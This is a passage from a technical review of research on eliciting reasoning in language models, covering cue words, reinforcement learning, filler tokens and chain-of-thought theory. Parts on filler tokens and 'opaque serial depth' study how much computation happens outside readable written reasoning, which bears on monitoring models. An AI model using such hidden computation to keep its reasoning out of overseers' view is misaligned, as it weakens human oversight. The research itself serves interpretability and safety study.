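When its reply began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, it followed "Chicken" with a worked solution to the given problem, and still used the word for a bird or food elsewhere. After the second edit, it followed "Okay" with an unrelated question and answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated the first edit with the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, the model scored 77% with "Chicken", compared with 18% for the unedited version.

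"Okay" still worked as a cue for reasoning after the word was removed from the mid-training data. It had also worked before mid-training, so the model had probably learned part of the association earlier.

They made a similar edit to an instruction, replacing "step by step" in the training data with "duck duck goose". After the edit, accuracy rose from 6% to 17% with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" and from 12% to 15% with "Think step by step". These scores are low, but they indicate that an instruction can start reasoning because of the text that followed it in training, even if its words don't describe reasoning.

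How much a cue helps depends on the model. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions, gained only 2 to 3 points from its best cues. The two models whose training data they edited had learned from many synthetic solutions with similar openings, which may make their cues unusually strong. GPT-3 predates the widespread use of such data, so it presumably learned to respond to "Let's think step by step" from more varied text, such as textbooks and online explanations.

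### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

Developers now train many models to reason without any special prompt, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models new ways to reason or increases how often they use the ones they already have.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k to compare models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions the base model could already write. The comparison is less convincing for problems with short numerical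 answers, because a model given many tries can guess them by luck.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. After much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many times they sampled it. The starting model's success rate on those problems may have been very low rather than zero. The starting model had already learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, so it wasn't a plain base model.

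Training can help a lot even when the base model already solves a problem on rare occasions. Suppose a solution needs three unusual moves, and the base model makes each one independently in 1% of its attempts. It will find the whole solution about once in a million tries, too rarely for an ordinary pass@k test to detect. Training on easier problems that need only one of the moves might raise each rate to 50%, and the model would then succeed in one try out of eight. The base model could already make each move, but for practical purposes it could not combine all three. Researchers can therefore agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether the model has gained an ability.

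Karan and Du (2025) strengthened the case for selection in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Without any training, they sampled from base models in a way that favors complete replies to which the model gives a high probability. If one reply is twice as probable as another, for example, raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely to be drawn. This brought base models close to the single-try scores of versions trained with reinforcement learning, though it took much more computation per answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that even randomly assigned rewards can improve some models' reasoning. Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are correct, so the training must have strengthened habits the models already had.

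In their cue experiments, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the models' next-token probabilities much more at the first two positions of the reply than at later ones. It raised the probability of the chosen opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. They then let one version of Olmo-3-7B start a reply and another finish it, and measured accuracy on MATH-500.

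| Who wrote the opening | Who wrote the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

The opening thus accounts for the whole difference on this benchmark. The result is harder to interpret when the trained model continues an opening written by the base model, because the opening ran two tokens past the first blank line. In some replies the base model may already have written an answer by then, leaving the trained model little to change.

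Training can also make a model's reasoning depend on a particular prompt. After Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B with reinforcement learning, it scored 90% on MATH-500 with the training prompt but only 54% with another. Adding the "Okay" cue to the other prompt raised the score to 92%. The model could still solve the problems, but the other prompt alone did not reliably start the reasoning it needed.

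The opening explains less of the gain on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the base version of Olmo-3-7B with the cue scored 23%, while the version the Allen Institute trained with reinforcement learning scored 35%. With 16 tries, the figures were 57% and 69%. The trained version also did better on the three other sets of harder competition problems, with one try and with 16. Each difference is uncertain, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but all favor the trained version. The differences could come from many small improvements later in the reply, or from solutions that the base model would find only with far more than 16 tries.

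As of October 2026, the evidence favors selection of existing abilities for short training runs that start from a base model and for moderately difficult problems. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from models' internal states that training mainly changes when a model uses reasoning it already has. The evidence for selection is much weaker for commercial models, whose developers combine several stages of training and don't release the base versions needed for comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such training may add abilities that no short cue can bring out.

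### Longer prompts with no outside tool

A single phrase starts a model reasoning but does not direct the steps that follow. Some researchers have built scaffolds that also direct those steps, by calling the same model several times with different instructions and passing the results between calls.

Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, gave models four tools they could call to break down the question, recall similar solved problems, check their work, or return to an earlier step and try something else. Each tool was the same model running under a separate prompt. With all four tools, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 improved from 26.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, or about five more problems out of 30.

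This gain is hard to attribute to the four calls. Ebouky and colleagues also let the model write code, so part of the gain may be system extension. The scaffold's main prompt told the model not to answer without reasoning and promised it a million dollars for a correct solution, while the baseline prompt only asked it to solve the problem. When Ebouky and colleagues tested the calls one at a time on 50 other mathematics problems, each of the four raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 53% to between 75% and 80%. The calls gave very different instructions but produced similar gains, which suggests that much of the benefit came from what they had in common, such as the main prompt and the extra room to write.

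Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) asked in *NeuReasoner* which kinds of task such a scaffold can improve. At each step, their software lets the model choose one of four "lenses" loosely based on brain networks, such as attention to wording or to other people's beliefs. The model also chooses one of six reasoning moves, such as splitting the question or checking an answer. The model then carries out both choices in separate calls and either continues or commits to an answer. Reaching an answer takes 11 to 39 calls on average, depending on the task.

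The study tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on seven tasks from experimental psychology, with scores scaled so that random choices get 0 and people get 1. Each Qwen3 model has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Averaged over the tasks and the three sizes, the non-thinking mode scored 0.26 alone and 1.55 with the scaffold, compared with 0.92 for the thinking mode.

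The scaffold did worse than the thinking mode on two of the tasks. In the "restless bandit", a player chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs drift over time. In the balloon task, each pump earns more but risks bursting the balloon and losing the winnings. Javadov and colleagues conclude that decisions under risk and uncertainty are difficult to recover through prompting alone. The scaffold still helped on the bandit task, where it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.15 to 0.85. On the balloon task, it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.05 to 0.06.

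A Qwen3 model's thinking and non-thinking modes share the same weights, and a setting in the prompt switches between them. The network can therefore already do whatever the thinking mode does better on these tasks, and a better prompt might get the non-thinking mode to do it too. NeuReasoner's failures show the limits of one scaffold, but they can't show what training added, because Javadov and colleagues did not test the base models.

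Javadov and colleagues checked whether the gains came only from extra computation by giving the plain model as many calls as the scaffold used. The plain model used them either to produce separate answers and take a majority vote, or to revise one answer repeatedly. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the scaffold beat both methods on all six tasks compared, though only barely on the balloon task. This supports the idea that the kind of reasoning matters as well as the amount.

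But the scores are very noisy. Without the scaffold, the three models, in order of size, averaged −0.41, 1.18 and 0.01, and the last average has a standard error of 0.76. The balloon comparison with equal calls uses a single game. Javadov and colleagues also report that the scaffold matches or beats the thinking mode on several mathematics tests, but the scaffold could run Python in those tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of the prompts.

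### When models reason by default

If these prompts work by starting a worked solution, they should do little for a model that already starts one. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models whose thinking mode can be turned on or off. With thinking off, an "Okay" cue raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 84% to 92% and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 87% to 94%, and roughly doubled the length of their replies. With thinking on, the cue changed each score by less than 0.1 points. The reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B didn't benefit either.

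These results fit the idea that the thinking models already reason without the cue. But they scored about 96% without it, so no prompt could have improved their scores much. A harder test might show a larger improvement.

The steering experiments are less affected by this ceiling. When He and colleagues steered models that already had the reasoning prompt, GSM8K scores changed by between −0.1 and +4.8 points, compared with gains of 25 to 66 points under the direct prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, which gained the most, still had room to improve on about a fifth of the problems. Most of the models were ordinary instruction-following models that needed a prompt to reason at length, but the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also gained from steering under the direct prompt, rising from 37% to 75% on GSM8K. The switch therefore still matters in a model trained to reason, because a prompt that asks for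 brevity can turn it off.

Cues can also lower accuracy. Under one of the two prompts, the *base* versions of Qwen3 did best when their replies opened with a line break or a blank line followed by "To". In thinking mode, these openings lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 10 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 7 points in the 14-billion-parameter model, and cut replies to about a third of their usual length. This is probably because "To" begins a short textbook solution, which is better than what the base model usually writes but worse than the long reasoning the trained model would otherwise produce.

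Wang and colleagues tested few cues in reasoning models, and only on one set of mathematics problems. Neither they nor He and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" on a leading commercial reasoning model. Their results give a reason to expect little from the phrase in such models, but they don't show that it generally does harm. Someone who wants to know whether it still helps a particular model can compare the accuracy and length of replies with and without it, using problems the model often gets wrong.

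## Meaningless filler tokens: more room to compute with no added information

Step-by-step prompts and reasoning cues raise scores by getting the model to write out a solution. Writing gives the model more positions to compute at and a record of its intermediate results. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, add positions but no record of intermediate results. An experimenter puts them after the question and makes the model answer immediately after them.

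The same filler follows every question, so it adds no information about any particular problem. It gives the network more positions where it can work on the question in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. If filler such as dots raises a score, this extra parallel computation is an obvious explanation. But filler also moves the answer further from the question, changes where attention goes, and may act as a cue about what kind of reply should follow, and any of these could also affect the score.

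### From no effect to an effect

The first tests of filler tokens found no benefit. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with dots, and it did no better than when it answered immediately. Sachan ran similar tests at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and reported in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't benefit either. A commenter on the post argued that a fixed string that is meaningless for every task can't provide information about any of them, so it should leave performance unchanged or harm it. This argument assumes that extra tokens can add only information.

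Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a network can learn to compute with dots. They used 3SUM, a problem in which the network must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the last three give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both totals end in zero. The work is easy to split across dots. The network can add 10 and 73 at one dot and 73 and 27 at another. In the next layer, it can search at each dot for a third number that completes the pair, and at the answer position it only has to check whether any of these searches succeeded.

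A small Llama network with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved lists of 12 three-digit numbers with 100% accuracy when it had filler dots. Without them it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as much training. With only six numbers, it learned the task with or without them. The dots made a difference only on longer lists, so they almost certainly provided computing capacity that the input alone lacked.

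But the network learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples included the written-out sums of the pairs. When it trained on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, it also didn't help to train on worked solutions in which each step depended on an earlier one. Steps in ordinary written reasoning mostly depend on earlier ones too, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots. They also pointed out that dots, unlike written steps, cannot take a network beyond the class of highly parallel problems it can already solve in one pass.

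By late 2025, some commercial models benefited from filler tokens without any known training to use them. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (2025), Greenblatt made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. Filler raised its score from 45% to 51%, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a million such comparisons. A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* (2026), found large gains for the most capable models on questions that chain two or three facts together.

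It is unclear why older models did not benefit. Filler may help only once a model can solve some of the problems in a single pass, and that ability has been growing. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* estimates that Opus 4.5, without written reasoning, solves half of the problems that take a person 3.5 minutes, and that the length of problem models can solve at this rate has doubled every nine months. Opus 4.5 also guessed how long each problem would take a person.

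### Repeating the question

Greenblatt found a similar gain when he repeated the problem several times instead of adding filler. Repetition adds no new facts, but it is a less clean test of extra computation than dots are. A model processes text from left to right, so it reaches "17 crates" before it has seen the question. When it processes the second copy, it can use all of the first, including the question.

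One problem that Pfau and colleagues designed shows how filler can help. The network had to count pairs of numbers that add up to zero, but the numbers were disguised and the key for decoding them came last, so the network couldn't work on them as it first read them. Accuracy was 79% when the network answered immediately, 94% when the filler repeated the disguised numbers after the key, and 95% when the decoded numbers were written out.

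*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measured the probabilities that many models gave to a fixed set of replies. Repeating an ordinary prompt shifted these probabilities in a similar way across models, and the effect of combining repetition with "Let's think step by step" was roughly the sum of their separate effects. The paper cites work by Leviathan and colleagues in which repetition improved the performance of models that don't reason by default. The consistent shift in probabilities could come from extra computation or from selection among answers the models could already produce, so it doesn't show why repetition helps.

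### Two open models with dots

Outsiders can't examine the internal states of the commercial models that Redwood Research tested. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) instead studied two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). The system prompt told the model to give only the answer. Five solved examples followed, each with the same filler as the real question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with the best filler reported. Kimi K2.5 is a later version trained to reason, but the researchers prevented it from writing any reasoning.

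| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – | – |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
| Letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | – |
| System of equations | Values of linked variables | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

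In the equations task, the prompt defines several variables with nonsense names, such as bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, along with some irrelevant ones, and asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and 129 in order, but may write only 129. Kimi K2 received an easier version.

The gain is most convincing on the equations. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 improved significantly with every length of filler, and each score comes from 800 problems. The result for DeepSeek V3 on two-fact addition is much weaker. Filler turned about 9% of the answers from wrong to right, but the score rose by only 3 points, so about 6% must have changed from right to wrong. Filler helped Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, slightly with letters and not at all with addition.

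Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Gains grew as the filler got longer, then leveled off and eventually shrank. Both findings fit the idea that the network uses the extra positions to compute. But scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse than ordered ones on one-fact addition, so the number of positions can't be the only thing that matters.

Moving the filler before the question is a better test, and when Brauer and colleagues did this, accuracy on these tasks didn't rise. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model can't use those dots to process the question. If the dots worked only as a cue to answer carefully, they might have helped in that position too.

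The dots helped DeepSeek V3 least on two-fact addition, where the network can look up both elements side by side, and most on the equations, where each step needs the one before. This is odd, because extra parallel room should help most when a problem has independent parts. The dots can't have lengthened the chain of computation, so all the steps must already fit within the network's 60 or so layers, as its 31% success rate without dots also suggests. More positions may make the same steps more reliable, perhaps by helping the network separate the relevant variables from the others.

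The effect also appears when the model produces the filler itself. When Brauer and colleagues let Kimi K2.5 do this, its score on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% when it counted to 25. These scores cover only the 71% of attempts in which the model followed the format, so part of the gain may come from differences in which attempts were excluded.

### Reading numbers from the dots

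Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the filler positions contain. This method converts a vector from an intermediate layer into token scores as if it had come from the final layer. For example, the highest-scoring number at a dot might be "74", the atomic number of tungsten.

On two-fact addition, the first element's number appeared early in the filler, the second element's number later, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. In DeepSeek V3's correct runs with ten dots, the first element's number was the top-scoring number in 79% of cases at the layer and position where it was clearest. By the same measure, the second element's number scored highest in 58% of cases and the sum in 88.5%.

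When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, scores pooled over all the filler positions showed both elements' numbers more clearly than in the correct runs, but the sum was among the top two numbers in only 2% of cases, compared with 22% when the answer was right. The model had evidently retrieved the two facts but failed to add them. If it had added them correctly and then chosen another answer, the sum should have ranked highly more often. Selection is therefore an unlikely explanation for these errors, although the lens can miss a value that the network stores in a form unlike its output vocabulary. With capital cities, the city's name was itself harder to find when the answer was wrong, so some of those errors came at an earlier step.

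The equations show that the filler positions hold more than a copy of the prompt. The middle value, 79 in the example, was among the five highest-scoring numbers in 95% of DeepSeek V3's correct runs. The starting value, 50, appears in the prompt but was among the top five in only 22% of those runs. When Brauer and colleagues scored each run using the numbers read from a different problem, the match rate for the middle value fell to about 1%.

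They also gave a Claude model the 50 highest-scoring tokens, without the question, and asked what the network had been working on. Claude's first two guesses contained the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and the network. Some of that success came from clues in the list. On DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums, the success rate fell from 82% to 36% when they removed everything but the numbers, because Claude could no longer use the names of elements to pick out the right numbers.

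### Moving the dots between problems

Information can be readable at the filler positions without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching to test whether the network uses it. As a model reads, it stores keys and values, which later positions use when they attend to earlier ones. The researchers copied only the filler positions' keys and values from one problem to another.

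For example, the original problem might be Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the filler might be copied from a donor problem, the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. If the filler carries the retrieved fact, copying it should push the answer toward 107. Over 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens. Over 409 pairs of equations, it rose from 236th to 15th.

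Brauer and colleagues then copied only some of the filler. In two-fact problems with 53 filler positions, they kept one element the same and changed the other. Copying just the 12 positions where the lens could read the first element produced 93% of the full change in ranking. Copying the other 41 positions had little effect and never replaced the answer, so the readable positions are the ones that matter.

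A higher rank still usually leaves the printed answer unchanged. The donor's answer was printed in only 13% of the one-fact pairs and 6% of the equation pairs, though copying the filler changed the answer in 35% of the equation pairs. The network uses results computed at the dots but doesn't rely on them alone. The answer position can still attend directly to the original question, which may explain why copying the filler seldom produces the donor's answer.

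### The ordinary computation, spread out

The answer position attends less to the question when filler is present. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the share of the answer position's attention that went to the question fell from about 16% without filler to 3–4% with it. Ten dots received 13%, and a hundred dots received 18%. The dots attended to the question and to one another, so part of the information reached the answer position through them.

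The model might use this new route for something like silent written reasoning, with one dot for each step. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens on DeepSeek V3 to compare how it processed 500 systems of equations with no filler, with 25 dots, and with written steps. Without filler, the successive values appeared at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but across many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it.

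The dots therefore seem to give the network more places to do its usual single-pass calculation. With written steps, the model can instead write 79 into the text and begin the next pass with that number available. Brauer and colleagues caution that the comparison rests on averaged images from one task and doesn't prove that the two algorithms differ. Still, a difference would fit the architecture, since dots can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, however many there are.

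This is a limited change in process. The filler dots don't appear to introduce a new method, but when they turn a wrong answer into a right one, the network presumably completes a calculation it would otherwise have got wrong. Sampling many answers without dots would show how often it completes the calculation anyway. If correct answers turned up at a steady rate for every equation, the dots would mainly be making an existing method more reliable.

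### When the choice of filler matters

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found less consistent results. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 problems, without filler and with a count from 1 to 100 as filler, for seven models whose replies they could control. The arithmetic problems have five to seven nested operations, and all prompts contained ten solved examples.

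| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

None of the open models clearly improved on nested arithmetic, though several did on multiplication. GPT-5.5 already scored above 98% on both without filler, so measuring an effect in the newest models would require harder problems.

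Claude Opus 4.6 showed an apparent gain from filler on nested arithmetic, rising from 62% to 92%. But it wrote out its reasoning, against instructions, in about 90% of its replies. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, which probably left the easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent written reasoning by starting the answer themselves. Its score with filler was 67% when they discarded replies with reasoning and about 57% when they prevented the reasoning. Discarding replies therefore inflated the score by about 10 points, nearly as much as the real gain from filler.

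With that control in place, Opus 4.5 behaved much like the models Brauer and colleagues studied. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its multiplication score from 72% to 81%. Repeating it before the question made little difference (73%). Removing the sentence that told the model about the filler made no difference, so Opus 4.5 wasn't simply obeying a hint to use the extra tokens.

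Qwen3-235B was much more sensitive to the kind of filler. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including animal names, prime numbers and digits of pi. In one multiplication test, 13 of them lowered accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples, but all 17 raised it when the prompt had two. The kinds that did the most harm without examples tended to help the most with five or ten. Extra room to compute can't explain that reversal, because the amount of filler stayed about the same.

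Filler could also change the type of reply Qwen3.5-397B gave. With ten examples and no filler, the model got 91% of the multiplication problems right. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised the score by 1.5 points, but adding animal names, fruits or colors lowered it to nearly zero, as the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote very long replies. This drop is a clear case of selection, in which supposedly meaningless words lead to a different kind of text.

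Training didn't make the benefit more reliable. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, starting from examples with many kinds of filler. On multiplication, the model soon settled on colors, fruits and radio alphabet words, but its advantage over using no filler didn't last in tests after training. Pfau and colleagues had taught a tiny network to benefit from filler by showing it solutions written in parallel parts, which reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't provide.

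### Gains that need no work on the question

The result that is hardest to explain by extra computation at the filler tokens comes from an experiment that blocked attention. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples and added counting after each problem as filler. The filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. They then stopped the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, so those positions could hold no information about the numbers to multiply. Accuracy was still 60.7%.

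A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems could be chance, but two other results make that less likely. The probability of the correct answer also rose by about the same amount with and without the block. In a second set of runs, with a lower baseline of 42%, accuracy was 47% with ordinary filler and 49% with the block. So this gain doesn't require the model to compute anything about the question at the filler positions. The count may change how the answer position distributes its attention, or that position's distance from the question may matter.

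The same model may use filler differently on another task. When Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code, animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. A simple classifier that read the internal states at the filler positions predicted the correct count 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers. Without filler, it was right 56% of the time, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The animal names evidently let more information about the answer build up, though the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model used it.

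Baherwani and colleagues also copied internal states from runs with animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Copying them in the first 30 or so of the 94 layers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the useful work happens early, because the states in the lowest layers contain little beyond the words themselves, so copying them is almost the same as swapping the filler. The results from higher layers are more informative. Copying at layer 50 recovered only about half of the difference, and copying at layer 70 or above recovered none, probably because whatever was useful in the filler's states had already reached the answer position.

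Reasoning can improve even without the extra positions that added tokens provide. Shi and colleagues, in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), argue that long meaningless strings rescale and shift the activations of the meaningful words, which makes important information easier for the network to use. They built a method that makes a similar adjustment directly, without adding tokens or training the model further, and report that it consistently improves reasoning.

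This mechanism can't account for everything Brauer and colleagues found. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so dots after a question can't change the activations of the question's own words. A general adjustment also wouldn't explain why filler copied from the silicon problem pushes the answer toward 107. The dots in DeepSeek V3 must hold results specific to the problem, and the network makes some use of those results. It is less certain how much of the rise from 31% to 61% on the equations depends on them, because the transplants measured their influence on individual answers, not their share of the gain.

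For the commercial models, the evidence is only behavioral. Opus 4.5 gains from filler after the question and hardly at all from filler before it, which suggests that it uses those later positions to process the question. But filler after the question also helped Qwen3-235B, even when the filler had no access to the question. Blocking the dots from the question in DeepSeek V3 would test this directly. If its score on the equations fell back to 31%, the whole gain would depend on computation on the problem at the dots' positions, and any gain that remained would have to come from something else.

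## Written reasoning: when intermediate steps make a new computation possible

A written intermediate step, unlike a filler dot, can carry a result from a network's last layer back to its first. Mathematicians have proved how much this could add to what a network computes, and experiments show how much of it trained models use. Models often use less than they could, partly because they can also write out steps toward an answer they already have.

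### A ball under one of five cups

Suppose a ball starts under the second of five cups, and the prompt lists six swaps: 2 and 5, 1 and 3, 5 and 4, 4 and 1, 2 and 3, 1 and 5. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces 5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 5. To write each number, the network needs only the previous position and the next swap. That is a small task for one forward pass, even if the list has 600 swaps.

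*Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each operation needs the result of the previous one. In a model with L layers, the token the model writes on pass T can depend on up to L × T layers in sequence. With 60 layers, an immediate answer can depend on up to 60 layers in sequence, and the sixth token on up to 360.

Written positions also let a reader follow the calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore defined *opaque* serial depth as the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token. For the cups, the opaque depth is still about 60 no matter how many positions the model writes. Redwood Research has turned the idea into a specific measure that AI companies could report. The measure would change if a new design fed internal vectors, instead of words, back into the network.

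A network that has to answer immediately can combine each pair of neighboring swaps into one rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on, instead of going through the swaps in order. Eight swaps take three rounds, and a thousand take about ten. So 60 layers might be enough for a very long list, but any fixed number of layers limits how long the list can be. A model that writes out intermediate steps can get past that limit by writing more of them.

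Adding up a list of numbers doesn't have this problem, because the order doesn't matter and a network can total everything in a fixed number of rounds. But the order of cup swaps matters. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves a ball from cup 1 to cup 3, while the opposite order moves it to cup 2. For up to four cups, mathematicians know how to work out the result of the swaps in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is, but nobody knows a way to do this for five.

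### What a longer chain adds in theory

The theorems compare a network with a circuit made of simple gates. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input gets. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes, and each can read any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow no faster than some polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. Earlier work had shown that a transformer whose numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of n can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers immediately.

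Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed how writing intermediate tokens before answering affects what a transformer can compute.

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Adding a list of numbers |
| About log n | At most slightly more | No concrete problem known |
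| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once | The five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving a system of linear equations |

More generally, if a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, can solve a problem in t steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can do whatever a transformer does with t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The number of tokens is therefore a computational resource much like running time.

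The limits in the table hold for ordinary transformers, but the positive results for n or more tokens need an idealized transformer. Its attention must spread evenly over the positions it selects, and no position can attend to itself. The network must also be able to normalize a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, each the output of one gate. Information stored with each position specifies the next gate's type and which two earlier values it takes as input. Attention retrieves those values, the feed-forward part computes the gate's output, and the network writes it as the next token. Each written value re-enters the network at the first layer, so all the layers are available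 again for computing the next gate.

Li and colleagues also show why a very short chain adds nothing. If a model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one whose every token matches what the network would have written. The number of chains stays manageable as long as the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n.

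For rearrangements of five objects, which include the cup problem, they prove that about n written steps are enough. They also prove that no transformer can solve every case in a single pass if TC0 is smaller than *NC1*, a class whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of n, as the pairwise method for swaps requires. Most specialists believe that TC0 is smaller, but no one has proved it.

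If the network's numbers have a fixed precision, as they do on real hardware, the limit can be proved without a conjecture. Li and colleagues show that a single pass then stays within *AC0*, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Suppose there are only two cups, and each entry in the list either swaps them or leaves them alone. The ball's final position then depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which AC0 circuits provably can't determine for long lists.

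Like other proofs about a single pass, these limits concern ever-longer lists and don't give the length at which a particular network fails. We can conclude even less about real models from the positive results, which show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. In Li and colleagues' version, the weights can also differ for each input length.

### Small networks that learn the problem from scratch

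Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Networks that had to answer immediately mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five answers, while those that wrote down the running result solved the task.

Written steps also give a network more to learn from, which could explain the gap. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another set of networks to predict the running result at each point in the input, but didn't let them write anything before answering. These networks also failed on this task. With the same extra training, even shallow networks did well on simple addition with remainders, which a network can do in parallel, for lists of reasonable length.

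He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many rearrangements in a list a network can track in a single pass. The task has 60 possible rearrangements and is as hard to do in parallel as the five cups. Without written steps, networks with two layers correctly tracked about the first 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Four-layer networks that wrote the running result were right every time on lists of up to 128 rearrangements.

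They then let trained networks write out their steps, but replaced the finished steps with filler, random tokens or a template before the networks answered. They prove that accuracy must then fall to the task's *ceiling*, the best average score of any circuit with a fixed number of layers. For long lists of these rearrangements, the ceiling they give is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. This figure must also depend on an unproved conjecture, because proving it unconditionally would show that TC0 is smaller than NC1. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

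He, Fan and colleagues count this as an exact match, but the ceiling can't explain all of it. The score fell to chance even on lists of eight, which a four-layer network trained without written steps can handle in one pass. The networks whose steps were removed failed on short lists because they had learned to rely on the steps. Removing the steps therefore shows only that a particular model depends on them, not that every model needs them.

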